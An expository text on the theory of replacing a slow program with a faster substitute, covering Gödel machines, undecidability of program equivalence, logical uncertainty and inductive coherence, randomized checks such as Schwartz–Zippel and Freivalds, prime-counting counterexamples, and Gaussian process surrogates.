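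If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. So the proof has to show that making the present rewrite is better than waiting for any other. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee is relative to the utility function and assumes that the axioms are consistent. The proof does not always require calculating expected utilities. For example, if a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for years, it may be easy to show that the rewrite will save more time than the few steps needed to make it.

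Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that two programs are equivalent on every input, even when only one output is needed. A Gödel machine has to prove only what affects its utility, so if only one output matters, a proof that the programs agree on that input is enough. The machine can also run a program and add the observed result to its theorems. Schmidhuber includes this option because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

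The initial proof searcher also differs from Hutter's in that it applies Levin search to short programs that write proofs. This is possible because checking a proof takes little computation. A short program can write a long, repetitive proof. If a 50-bit program writes a 1,000-bit proof, the search is slowed by a factor of about 10^15 instead of 10^301. This helps only with proofs that have such a short description, and 10^15 is still a very large factor.

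Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful from its axioms. Some later systems named after it don't require a proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as searching over modified versions of a coding agent, keeping an archive of them and evaluating them on benchmarks. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change when there is enough statistical evidence of improvement, and limit the risk of wrong acceptances over the whole series of changes. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a formal proof, and that stricter tests will also reject some real improvements.

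### Equivalences that no procedure can decide or prove

A faster computer would speed up all of these searches, but some limits would remain. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Computing the same function as the target is such a property, so equivalence to the target is undecidable.

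If a target program halts on every input and prints a number, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is equivalent to it. For any program Q, we can build a program p that, on input x, runs Q for x steps. If Q has not halted by then, p prints the target's output on x. Otherwise, p prints that output plus one. So p is equivalent to the target exactly when Q never halts. A procedure that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

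This argument depends on having infinitely many inputs. If two programs always halt, running both on a particular input shows whether they agree on it, although this may take far too long. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Gödel machines, which will encounter only a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

Hutter's algorithm only has to find proofs that exist, not decide every case, but some true equivalences have no proof in a given formal system. Let Q be a program that searches for a contradiction in the system and halts if it finds one. If the system is consistent, Q never halts, so the program p built from this Q is equivalent to the target. A proof of this equivalence in the system would prove that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms can prove its own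 consistency, so such a system can't prove this equivalence.

Hutter's own algorithm is another example, as the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him. The algorithm gives the same outputs as the target if the formal system proves only truths. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that a program that always prints 0 is equivalent to the target, and the algorithm might run that program. Proving the algorithm correct within the system would again require proving the system consistent.

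These examples are artificial, but every computable function has programs whose correctness a given system can't prove. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, notes that no procedure can list all the programs for a given function. Without its time limits, Process A would list every program that the system proves equivalent to the target. So if the system proves only truths, the list must omit some equivalent programs. Stronger axioms would add some of them, but the same argument applies to the stronger system.

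Even so, if the target halts on x, a step-by-step record of its run proves what it prints for that single input. The question is whether a much shorter proof exists.

### Functions with no fastest program

Hutter guarantees a speed close to that of the fastest program with a proof. The restriction to programs with proofs is necessary because some functions have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. *Favorite Theorems* (2005) gives an example of his speed-up theorem, a yes-or-no problem for which any program that takes t(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes log t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Every program for such a problem must be extremely slow, because otherwise taking logarithms a few times would leave no running time.

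Blum's construction numbers all programs 0, 1, 2, ... and gives each a minimum running time, with lower minimums for later programs. On each input, it searches for a program that runs faster than its minimum and gives a different output from that program, which rules the program out. Checking the early programs takes most of the time, but each program is ruled out at most once. So after some point, the checks on the first u programs no longer affect the outputs, and a faster program can skip them if it has a table of the earlier results.

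Nobody can compute in advance how long the table has to be. As van Emde Boas explains, the faster program can instead store only how many of the first u programs the construction will ever rule out. That number is between 0 and u, which gives u + 1 candidate programs, all about equally fast. At least one of them is correct, and none is wrong on more than u inputs, but there is no general method for finding out which one is correct. Blum proved in 1971 that, for a large enough speed-up, no computable procedure can turn every program for such a function into a faster one. Hutter's algorithm is consistent with these results because it ignores programs without a proof of correctness. The faster program may also be faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000, which would make it useless in practice.

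### Targets with no cheap substitute

Some targets have no equivalent program that is much faster. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Let t(n) be a time limit that can be computed in about t(n) steps, such as n³ or 2^n. Then some yes-or-no problem has a program that takes about t(n) steps on inputs of length n, but no program whose running time grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). With t(n) = 2^n, this gives a target that takes exponential time and has no polynomial-time equivalent.

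The proof resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. It uses a program D that takes another program's code as input. D simulates that program on its own code for up to t(n) steps, where n is the code's length, and if the simulation finishes, D gives the opposite answer. Suppose some much faster program p is equivalent to D. Adding enough unused instructions to p makes its code long enough for D's simulation of it to finish within the limit. D's answer on that code is then the opposite of p's, so the two programs are not equivalent.

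*Favorite Theorems* points out that the speed-up theorem doesn't contradict this, because the running times in it do not meet the condition on t(n). Without that condition, the hierarchy theorem can fail. Allan Borodin and Boris Trakhtenbrot independently proved that there are computable time limits t(n) for which every problem solvable in 2^t(n) steps is also solvable in t(n) steps.

No proof search can find a fast equivalent of a program such as D, because none exists. A fast program can still agree with D on a particular input, since either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right answer. Knowing which one does requires a run of D, a short proof about that output, or some other evidence. Complexity theorists don't expect every output of such exponential-time programs to have a short proof, although nobody has ruled it out.

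## Giving a probability to an equivalence that has not been proved

A programmer who rewrites a slow routine to make it faster usually has good reasons to think the new version gives the same answers, but rarely a proof. After running the fast version, how confident should the programmer be that the slow one would have given the same answer?

Let f be the target program, g the substitute and x an input. Then

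|P(f(x)=1) − P(g(x)=1)| ≤ P(f(x)≠g(x)).

The probabilities of f(x)=1 and g(x)=1 differ by at most the probability that the two programs disagree. Each is the probability that both programs print 1 plus the probability that only that program does. The first term is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract. In the remaining cases the programs disagree, so together these cases can't be more probable than disagreement itself. If g has a 0.7 chance of printing 1 and the chance of disagreement is 0.05, then f prints 1 with a probability between 0.65 and 0.75.

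Once we have run g on x and seen it print 1, f and g agree at x exactly when f(x)=1. If agreement at x has probability 0.95, so does f(x)=1. If 0.95 is instead the probability that the programs are equivalent, f(x)=1 has a probability of at least 0.95, because programs that differ on other inputs may still agree at x.

The chances of disagreement can add up along a chain of substitutes. If f agrees with g with probability 0.95, and g agrees with an even faster program h with probability 0.95, then f agrees with h with probability at least 0.90. After twenty such steps, this lower bound falls to zero.

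The probability that f and g agree also depends on what g printed. Suppose f prints 1 on about 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and g gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whichever answer is right.

| f(x) | g(x) | Probability before running g | Probability after g prints 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0095 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9405 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0495 | 0.84 |

Before g runs, the probability that its answer is right is 0.95. If g prints 1, that probability falls to 0.16, because most of g's 1s are mistakes. If g prints 0, it rises above 0.999. So knowing only that g is right 95% of the time isn't enough to judge how far to trust a particular answer.

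### What a coherent reasoner already knows

The inequality follows from the rule that P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Yuan lists this as one of three axioms for coherence; the other two give probability 1 to a trivial truth and equal probabilities to equivalent statements. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, use a shorter definition. Let T be a formal theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent with respect to T if

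- P(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ of T, and
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

In 1964, Haim Gaifman showed that every coherent P corresponds to a way of spreading probability over lists that mark every sentence true or false, mark everything in T true, and contain no contradiction. There are infinitely many such lists because T leaves some sentences undecided. P(φ) is the total probability of the lists that mark φ true.

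If f halts on x and prints 1, the record of its run gives a proof of this in T, so every list marks "f(x)=1" true. A coherent reasoner therefore knows the output of every program that halts and does not need a substitute computation.

A coherent reasoner can still doubt a true equivalence, because some true equivalences have no proof in T. It may give one of these a probability of 0.9 while being certain, for each input, that the two programs agree on it. Someone with a slow target program usually wants to know just one output, and doesn't need to know whether the equivalence holds in general.

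### Beliefs while the program is still running

No computable function is coherent, so researchers have looked at computable approximations. An approximation scheme is a program M that takes a number n and a sentence φ and returns a probability Mₙ(φ). A larger n gives M more time to compute. In 2012, Demski proposed studying schemes whose probabilities need only converge to coherent values as n grows.

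This requirement is too weak to help with a slow program, since it allows any beliefs until the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probability 1 both to the claim that a program prints 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it prints 1. If the reasoner corrects both values after running the program, it can still be coherent in the limit. Until then, it can violate the agreement inequality just as badly. Demski also required that every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols have probability 1 at stage n, but this changes little, because a sentence can still have an arbitrary probability until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

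Hacking's weakened coherence requires probabilities to respect an implication only after someone has proved it. "g(x)=1 and f(x)=g(x)" implies "f(x)=1" in one obvious step, so a reasoner who has taken that step and computed that g(x)=1 must make f(x)=1 at least as probable as f(x)=g(x). This agreement inequality therefore doesn't require logical omniscience. But the rule doesn't determine whether agreement should have a probability of 0.95 or 0.05.

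Mathematicians do come up with such numbers. In the discussion below Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend mentions that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong but still passes this test at 0.1. The probability that it is right then rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. With 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would rise only to about 0.56. Both 0.1 and 0.4 are consistent with the rules that Hacking keeps, so the size of the increase depends entirely on Corfield's judgement.

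Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a way for a limited reasoner to imitate Gaifman's lists. The reasoner spreads its probability over assignments of true and false in which it has found no contradiction, and discards an assignment as soon as it finds one. The table above is a small example. Both programs are deterministic, so three of its four rows are logically impossible, but the reasoner doesn't know which three. Running g removes two rows, and running f would remove one more. This describes how beliefs change as the reasoner finds contradictions, but the reasoner also needs starting probabilities for the rows.

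In a 2014 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and updates them on observations. According to MIRI's *New report*, the main technical difficulty was to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to meet it, without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn from evidence.

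Christiano also suggested treating mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, much as doctors use an unseen disease to explain several symptoms. If someone counts a tray of eggs by rows and then by columns and gets the same total, arithmetic explains the match. Observations that arithmetic helps explain can also be evidence about arithmetic. So a reasoner might learn about a slow program's output from a reading on somebody else's computer, or from an experiment whose result depends on that output. The earlier ten-bit example worked this way because successful predictions raised the probability that two programs agreed.

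This gives a reasoner more sources of evidence, but the starting probabilities still matter. Soares and Fallenstein thought neither Christiano's prior nor Demski's was fully satisfactory. They attributed part of the difficulty to uncertainty about which properties of a prior are desirable and which are possible.

### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues add a condition on beliefs at finite times. If a fast program can find a pattern in which statements are provable, the reasoner must start following that pattern soon after, even if the proofs are far too long to find.

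They call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … quickly computable if some program prints the sentences in order and reaches φₙ in time polynomial in n. The sequence "f(1)=1", "f(2)=1", "f(3)=1", … is quickly computable even if f is extremely slow, because writing the sentences down doesn't require running f. An approximation scheme M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0 as n grows, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
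- If a sequence φₙ is quickly computable, and T proves that each sentence implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If the sequences φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ are quickly computable, and T proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

Most of the useful consequences come from the last condition. Suppose that f(n) prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. Exactly one of "f(n)=0", "f(n)=1" and "neither" is true for each n, so the sum of their probabilities approaches 1 as n grows. For large n, the probabilities of the two outputs therefore can't add up to much more than 1, whether or not the reasoner has had time to run f(n). The scheme must also be coherent in the limit, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable.

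Now suppose that f and g are equivalent programs that always halt. For every n, exactly one of "f(n)=1", "f(n)≠1" and ⊥ is true. The same holds if we replace "f(n)=1" with "g(n)=1". Both sets of probabilities therefore tend to a total of 1, and subtracting one from the other gives

Mₙ(f(n)=1) − Mₙ(g(n)=1) → 0.

So the reasoner eventually gives the two programs nearly the same probability of printing 1, even if the shortest proofs that the programs agree grow faster than exponentially in n.

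If g runs in polynomial time, the conclusion is stronger. A fast program can run g on each n and write down the sentence saying that f(n) has the same output. Each of these sentences is a theorem, and the third condition requires the probabilities in any quickly computable sequence of theorems to approach 1. In the Fibonacci example, the fast program looks up the last digit in the table of 60. For every large enough n, an inductively coherent reasoner must therefore be almost certain of the last digit that naive recursion would print for F(n).

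The guarantee requires only a separate proof for each input that f and g give the same output, not a single proof covering every input. If f and g are equivalent, these separate proofs always exist when both programs halt. The guarantee therefore covers equivalences that Hutter's algorithm can't use because no general proof exists.

### An algorithm that meets the conditions

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Demski, starting with a procedure that no computer could carry out. The procedure runs a random program by feeding coin flips to a universal computer, and reads the output as a list of sentences. It accepts the list if it is consistent with T and with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards the whole list. It then draws another program and repeats forever. With probability 1, this process eventually decides every sentence, and P*(φ) is the probability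 that it accepts φ.

As in Solomonoff induction, shorter programs get more weight. If a 20-bit program prints φ and nothing else, and φ doesn't contradict T, then P*(φ) is at least 2^(−20), because that program has a 2^(−20) chance of being drawn first.

At stage n, the computable version uses only the first n axioms of T and draws 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each. It runs each string as a program for 2ⁿ steps and looks for contradictions whose proofs have at most 2ⁿ symbols. It also rejects a set of sentences if there is some further sentence such that adding either it or its negation would lead to a contradiction. Mₙ(φ) is the proportion of all possible draws in which the algorithm accepts φ.

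Suppose a 30-bit program prints the correct last digits of the Fibonacci numbers. Once n is well above 30, the program is almost certain to be among the 2ⁿ draws. The algorithm accepts it unless it has already accepted a conflicting list. Every sentence the program prints is a theorem, so a conflicting list contradicts arithmetic, and the algorithm will find the contradiction and remove the list if it searches long enough. For a target whose outputs have no short proofs, that search may take as long as running the target.

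The algorithm also needs an impractical amount of computation. At n = 5 there are 32 strings of 32 bits, so a literal calculation of the probabilities has to cover 2^1024 possible draws, or about 1.8 × 10^308, while naive recursion computes F(5) in 15 calls. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues say that their result limits the number of stages before the reasoner follows a pattern, but not the time each stage takes. Inductive coherence describes what good beliefs about a slow program would look like at a finite time. The algorithm shows that a computable method can produce such beliefs, but it doesn't save any computation.

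Inductive coherence also misses some patterns. Suppose f and g disagree on a tenth of their inputs, with no quick way to tell which ones. The agreement inequality still holds in the limit, because it depends only on dividing the possibilities into exclusive cases. But inductive coherence does not require the probability of agreement to approach 0.9. Similarly, an inductively coherent reasoner need not give a remote digit of π a one-in-ten chance of being a 7.

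MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* illustrates the gap with a choice between the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort is usually faster, but it may not be on a particular dataset, and running both to find out would take longer than just picking one. A sensible estimate needs to take into account how often quicksort has been faster in similar cases. Other algorithms could learn such frequencies, including one that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) built for a problem they call the Benford test, but MIRI found it hard to combine the two kinds of method. Logical induction combined them later that year.

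### Certainty about every true equivalence has a price

P* gives positive probability to every sentence that doesn't contradict T. If T can neither prove nor refute an equivalence, P* therefore gives it a probability below 1, even if the equivalence is true and the programs agree on every input anyone tries. One might prefer a reasoner whose confidence in a true general claim approaches certainty as successful cases accumulate.

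In July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this preference conflicts with another reasonable one. Their result concerns Π₁ and Π₂ statements. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number x has property P", where a computation can check P for any given x. "f(x)=g(x) for every x" is a Π₁ statement if both programs are known to halt. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that x and y have property P", where P is again checkable. "f halts on every input" is a Π₂ statement because it means that for every x there is a number of steps after which f has halted. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner that converges to probability 1 on true Π₁ statements, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ statements.

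A short argument shows why such a conflict arises for a computable approximation scheme that is coherent in the limit. If f does not halt on every input, there is an x on which it runs forever. Then "f never halts on x" is a true Π₁ statement, so its probability tends to 1, and the probability that f halts on every input tends to 0. Now suppose that whenever a program does halt on every input, the limiting probability that it does so is at least 0.01. Then a computable procedure could classify programs by checking whether this probability is currently above or below 0.005, and for every program it would settle on the right answer after its answer has changed finitely many times. Computability theory shows that no such procedure exists. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01, so some programs that halt on every input must get a limiting probability below that number.

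Hutter and three colleagues defined a prior over logical sentences in 2013, but Soares and Fallenstein report that no computable method can approximate it, because of Sawin and Demski's theorem. A reasoner can still be highly confident in a particular equivalence, or certain of one that somebody has proved. But a reasoner that would become certain of every true equivalence by watching cases succeed would also have to disbelieve some true claims that a particular program always halts.

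### How much one output reveals about another

In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT (2016), asks whether a good method for assigning probabilities to outputs could be used to find out which computations are related. The predictor starts with a list K of outputs it already knows, which doesn't include the outputs of two computations, X and Y. The more its probabilities for Y change when X's output is added to K, the more informative X is about Y. One can measure this change by, for example, how much the predictor's uncertainty falls or how much probability moves to the true answer.

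This quantity differs from information in ordinary probability theory. Let X and Y be two difficult, unrelated computations that each print 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let Z print 1 exactly when X and Y differ. In the ordinary theory, learning Y gives no information about Z, because X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But knowing Y helps a predictor with limited time to predict Z, because it can use all its time on X instead of dividing it between X and Y. In Benson-Tilsen's illustration, its probability for the correct value of Z might rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which removes about 0.28 of the one bit of uncertainty.

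He hoped that the measure could detect when parts of different hypotheses mean the same thing. For example, a particle-by-particle physical model of a chair and a wire-frame drawing of it look nothing alike as programs, but each is informative about the other if the question is what happens when someone tips the chair by 60 degrees. Benson-Tilsen, crediting Sam Eisenstat, suggests that it might be possible to recognise what most programs do, despite Rice's theorem.

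He nevertheless says at the start that he doesn't think the idea works as stated. The measure detects a connection only if the predictor doesn't already have the answer. If the predictor is powerful enough to compute Y, nothing will improve its prediction of Y, not even a perfect copy of Y. Giving the predictor a long list K makes this worse, because a predictor with enough time to read the list could compute Y instead.

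Finding parts inside a hypothesis raises further problems. Benson-Tilsen doubts that programs divide neatly into parts with separate jobs. Even if a part does represent a chair, recognising it may take more work than answering the question about the chair directly. The procedure that selects the part can also compute Y itself and then choose bits of the other program's run that happen to match the answer, so that the run contributes nothing.

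The objections about parts don't apply when we compare the final outputs of two whole programs, and the predictor's ignorance is less of a problem when the target is too slow to run. But the measure captures informativeness rather than agreement, so a program that always prints the opposite of f scores as high as one equivalent to f. The measure also depends on the predictor's existing beliefs about how the programs are related. If the predictor wrongly treats two equivalent programs f and g as unrelated, learning g(x) won't change its probabilities for f(x), and the measure will show no connection between them.

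## Comparing two programs on sampled inputs

A reasoner who wants to use a fast program g in place of a slow target f can start by running both on some inputs and counting how often they agree. Suppose the reasoner draws 300 inputs independently at random, and the programs agree on all of them. If they disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of this result would be below 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The reasoner can then be 95% confident that f and g disagree on at most 1% of inputs, weighting each input by its probability of being drawn. For n draws without a disagreement, the upper limit on the disagreement rate at the same confidence level is about 3/n. Lowering this limit to one in a million takes about three million draws, each requiring a run of f. If each run takes an hour, that is about 342 years of computing.

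Even when disagreement is rare, g can be wrong on the one input that matters. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. A program that tests only for divisibility by 4 is therefore wrong for 3 years in every 400, or 0.75%. Comparing it with a correct program on 300 years drawn at random, with replacement, from a 400-year cycle has about a one-in-ten chance of finding no disagreement. The 1% limit would then be true, but the simpler program would still call 2100 a leap year.

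If all the draws come from the years 1901 to 2099, the two calendar programs agree every time. A slow target similarly restricts the draws, because the reasoner can use only inputs on which the target finishes. For the naive Fibonacci recursion, that means n up to about 60, and no number of draws from that range puts a bound on the chance of disagreement at n = 1000.

Sampling also leaves open whether the programs are equivalent, and two reasoners who see the same samples can reach very different probabilities of equivalence solely because they started with different beliefs. Suppose the first reasoner starts out thinking that every rate of disagreement between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 300 agreements, this reasoner's probability that the next draw agrees is 301/302. But if there are N possible inputs, the probability that the programs agree on all of them is only 301/(N+1), or about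 1.6 × 10^(−17) for 64-bit inputs. The second reasoner starts with a probability of one half that the programs are equivalent and spreads the other half evenly over the possible rates. After the same 300 draws, this reasoner's probability of equivalence is 301/302.

### Algebra that makes disagreements common

Sampling works much better when programs that differ at all must differ on many inputs. Suppose f and g both compute polynomials in several variables, such as x²y + 3z. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats, so this one has degree 3. If f and g are different polynomials of degree at most d, and each variable's value is picked at random from q possible numbers, the chance that f and g agree is at most d/q. This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) credits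 to DeMillo and Lipton, Zippel, and Schwartz, who published it between 1978 and 1980.

With one variable, the lemma holds because f − g is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d zeros. *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) outlines the proof for more variables, which adds them one at a time. If k is the highest power of the last variable in f − g, the coefficient of that power is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/q. If it isn't zero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in the last one, which is zero with probability at most k/q. The two bounds add up to d/q.

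For example, take a 20 × 20 table of numbers whose ith row is 1, xᵢ, xᵢ², …, xᵢ^19. A textbook theorem states that its determinant is the product of all 190 differences xⱼ − xᵢ with i < j. Checking this by expanding the determinant would involve 20! terms, or about 2.4 × 10^18, but computing both sides at one point takes only a few thousand arithmetic operations. Both sides have degree 190, so if the theorem were false and each variable were drawn at random from a trillion integers, the two sides would match with probability at most 190/10^12, or less than one in five billion.

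One match at a random point is therefore strong evidence that the polynomials agree everywhere, including at points too large to compute with. The guarantee holds for every fixed pair of polynomials, but someone who knows the point in advance can write a wrong polynomial that passes there. The guarantee also weakens when a search tries many candidates. After a million wrong candidates, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 0.0002.

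*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* applies the lemma to formulas for predicting the effects of an intervention. These formulas contain fractions, so the paper's method first multiplies out the denominators to get a polynomial whose degree it can bound. For general formulas built from additions and multiplications, nobody has found a polynomial-time method that avoids the random choice.

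Freivalds' check of a matrix product works in a similar way. To test whether AB = C for n × n matrices, the check compares A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random vector whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If C is wrong, some row of D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in position j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, that row times r can be zero for at most one of the two values of r's jth entry. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, a bound that *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) states as a theorem. Twenty independent trials reduce the bound to 1/1,048,576.

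For n = 10,000, the twenty trials take about 1.2 × 10^10 operations, compared with 2 × 10^12 for multiplying the matrices by the standard method. Checking random entries would be far less effective. If one of the 10^8 entries of C is wrong, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, whereas each random vector reveals the error half the time.

### Program checking

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made this into a general method in 1989, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their checker is a randomised program that receives an input x and a program P meant to compute a function f. It can run P on x and on any other inputs it chooses. The checker must accept with high probability if P is right on every input, and reject with high probability if P is wrong on x. Not counting the time spent running P, the checker must be faster than any known way of computing f, so it can't simply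 compute f itself.

One of their examples is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same except for the labels on their points. Suppose P claims that networks G and H are different. The checker flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks P which one it chose. If G and H are different, a correct P gives the right answer every time. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't show which one was chosen, so P has only a one-half chance of being right. After twenty rounds, a false claim survives with probability below one in a million.

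Unlike ordinary sampling, a checker therefore tests the answer on the particular input the reasoner cares about, and it never runs the slow target. In a 1990 paper, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that a program that is usually right can sometimes be used to get reliable answers on every input. Suppose a function f satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with all sums taken modulo some number m, and a program g agrees with f on 99% of inputs. The reasoner can find f(x) by choosing r uniformly at random and computing g(x + r) − g(r). Since x + r and r are each uniformly random, g is right on both with probability at least 0.98. The majority answer from 21 independent choices of r is wrong with probability below one in a trillion, even if g is wrong on x.

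All these methods depend on a known fact about f, such as its degree or how its values add. Without one, two programs can agree on many sampled inputs and still differ on others.

### Patterns that fail beyond the reach of computation

The integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, written li(x), approximates π(x), the number of primes up to x. When x is one million, π(x) is 78,498 and li(x) is about 78,628. Gauss checked that π(x) < li(x) for values up to three million. By 1914, the numerical evidence that this inequality always held was "overwhelming", according to Chao and Plymen's *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*. That year, J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often.

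In *An analytic method for bounding ψ(x)*, Büthe (2015) proved that π(x) < li(x) for every x from 2 to 10^19. He did this without counting the primes. He used the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, to calculate bounds at many points, and then proved that the bounds could not change much between those points. So a slow program that computes π(x) and prints whether it is below li(x) agrees throughout this range with a program that always prints "yes", but the two programs are not equivalent.

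The lowest region where anyone has proved that the inequality fails is near 1.4 × 10^316. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found it in 2000. *Correlations of error terms for weighted prime counting functions* (2025) calls their evidence that it contains the first failure "convincing", but this evidence isn't a proof. In *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)*, Revers (2025) lists 13 places where an earlier failure is conceivable. He uses a test quantity that averages about −1 and is positive near a likely failure. Its highest value among the 13 is −0.03, near 10^190. Revers also shows that the region near 10^316 contains more than 4.6 × 10^154 consecutive integers where the inequality fails, although *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) reports that nobody could name one as of 2014.

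Random draws from a wider range would not have helped much. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, under standard unproved assumptions about the zeros, that the failures make up about 0.00000026 of all numbers when every order of magnitude counts equally. Even someone who could run the slow program on inputs of any size would need over eleven million such draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

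Littlewood's theorem also helps explain why small cases were a poor guide. By the theorem, π(x) exceeds li(x) infinitely often by at least a constant times √x · log log log x / log x. The triple logarithm is 0.99 at Gauss's three million, 1.33 at 10^19 and 1.89 at 10^316. Checking up to 10^19 instead of three million therefore multiplies the range by more than a trillion but increases the triple logarithm by only a third.

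The Mertens conjecture is a more extreme case. The Mertens function M(x) takes the whole numbers up to x that no square above 1 divides, and subtracts the count of those with an odd number of prime factors from the count of those with an even number. In 1897, Franz Mertens computed it by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for every x > 1. Robert von Sterneck later tabulated selected values up to five million and proposed the stronger limit of ½√x for x > 200. Hurst (2026) recounts in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* that this stronger limit fails near 7.76 × 10^9.

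Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved Mertens' own conjecture in 1985 without finding a counterexample, and nobody has found one since. |M(x)| is at most 0.571√x for every x from 33 to 10^16, and Hurst's new value at 10^25 is about 0.08 of the square root. But Hurst also proved, in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (2016), that M(x)/√x comes arbitrarily close to 1.826, or goes above it, for arbitrarily large x.

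Odlyzko and te Riele wrote M(x)/√x approximately as a sum of waves in log x, with one wave for each zero of the zeta function. If the conjecture were true, the sum could never exceed 1. They used a fast algorithm to find a value of log x at which enough waves peak together for the sum to exceed 1. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, used a better search to show that the first counterexample is below exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 × 10^18 digits. Computed values of M(x)/√x had first suggested that there was no counterexample. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune later extrapolated from the computed peaks and put the first counterexample near exp(5.15 × 10^23), an exponent about 26,000 times larger than the one in Kim and Nguyen's bound.

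Finding the exact place seems hopeless for now. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) shows that confirming the conjecture up to exp(10^19) would also rule out certain zeros of the zeta function up to height exp(10^16).

### Approximate substitutes

Many programs that require a lot of computation return a quantity, such as the temperature in a climate simulation, for which an approximate answer is good enough. An approximate substitute for such a program is called a surrogate or emulator. A common kind is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown outputs as jointly normally distributed, with outputs at nearby inputs strongly correlated. After a few runs of the original program, the Gaussian process gives an estimate and an error bar for every other input.

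Suppose a target has one numerical input, and before any runs the reasoner expects each output to be 10, give or take 2 (one standard deviation). The reasoner assumes that outputs at distance s have a correlation of exp(−s²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can vary. Two runs give f(0) = 12 and f(2) = 11. The standard formulas then give these predictions for f(1):

| Length scale ℓ | Estimate of f(1) | Standard deviation |
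|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 0.16 |

The data are the same in every row, so the error bar shrinks from 2.0 to 0.16 only because the reasoner assumes a smoother function. In practice, people estimate ℓ from the runs, but a few widely spaced runs contain little information about it. This correlation formula also assumes that the function can be differentiated any number of times, which rules out jumps and corners. The Matérn formulas, a common alternative, allow rougher functions. All these formulas fail for a target such as the nth digit of π, because neighbouring outputs have no apparent connection. Far from the runs, the estimate returns to the starting assumption, so with ℓ = 1 the prediction for f(5) is 10.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0.

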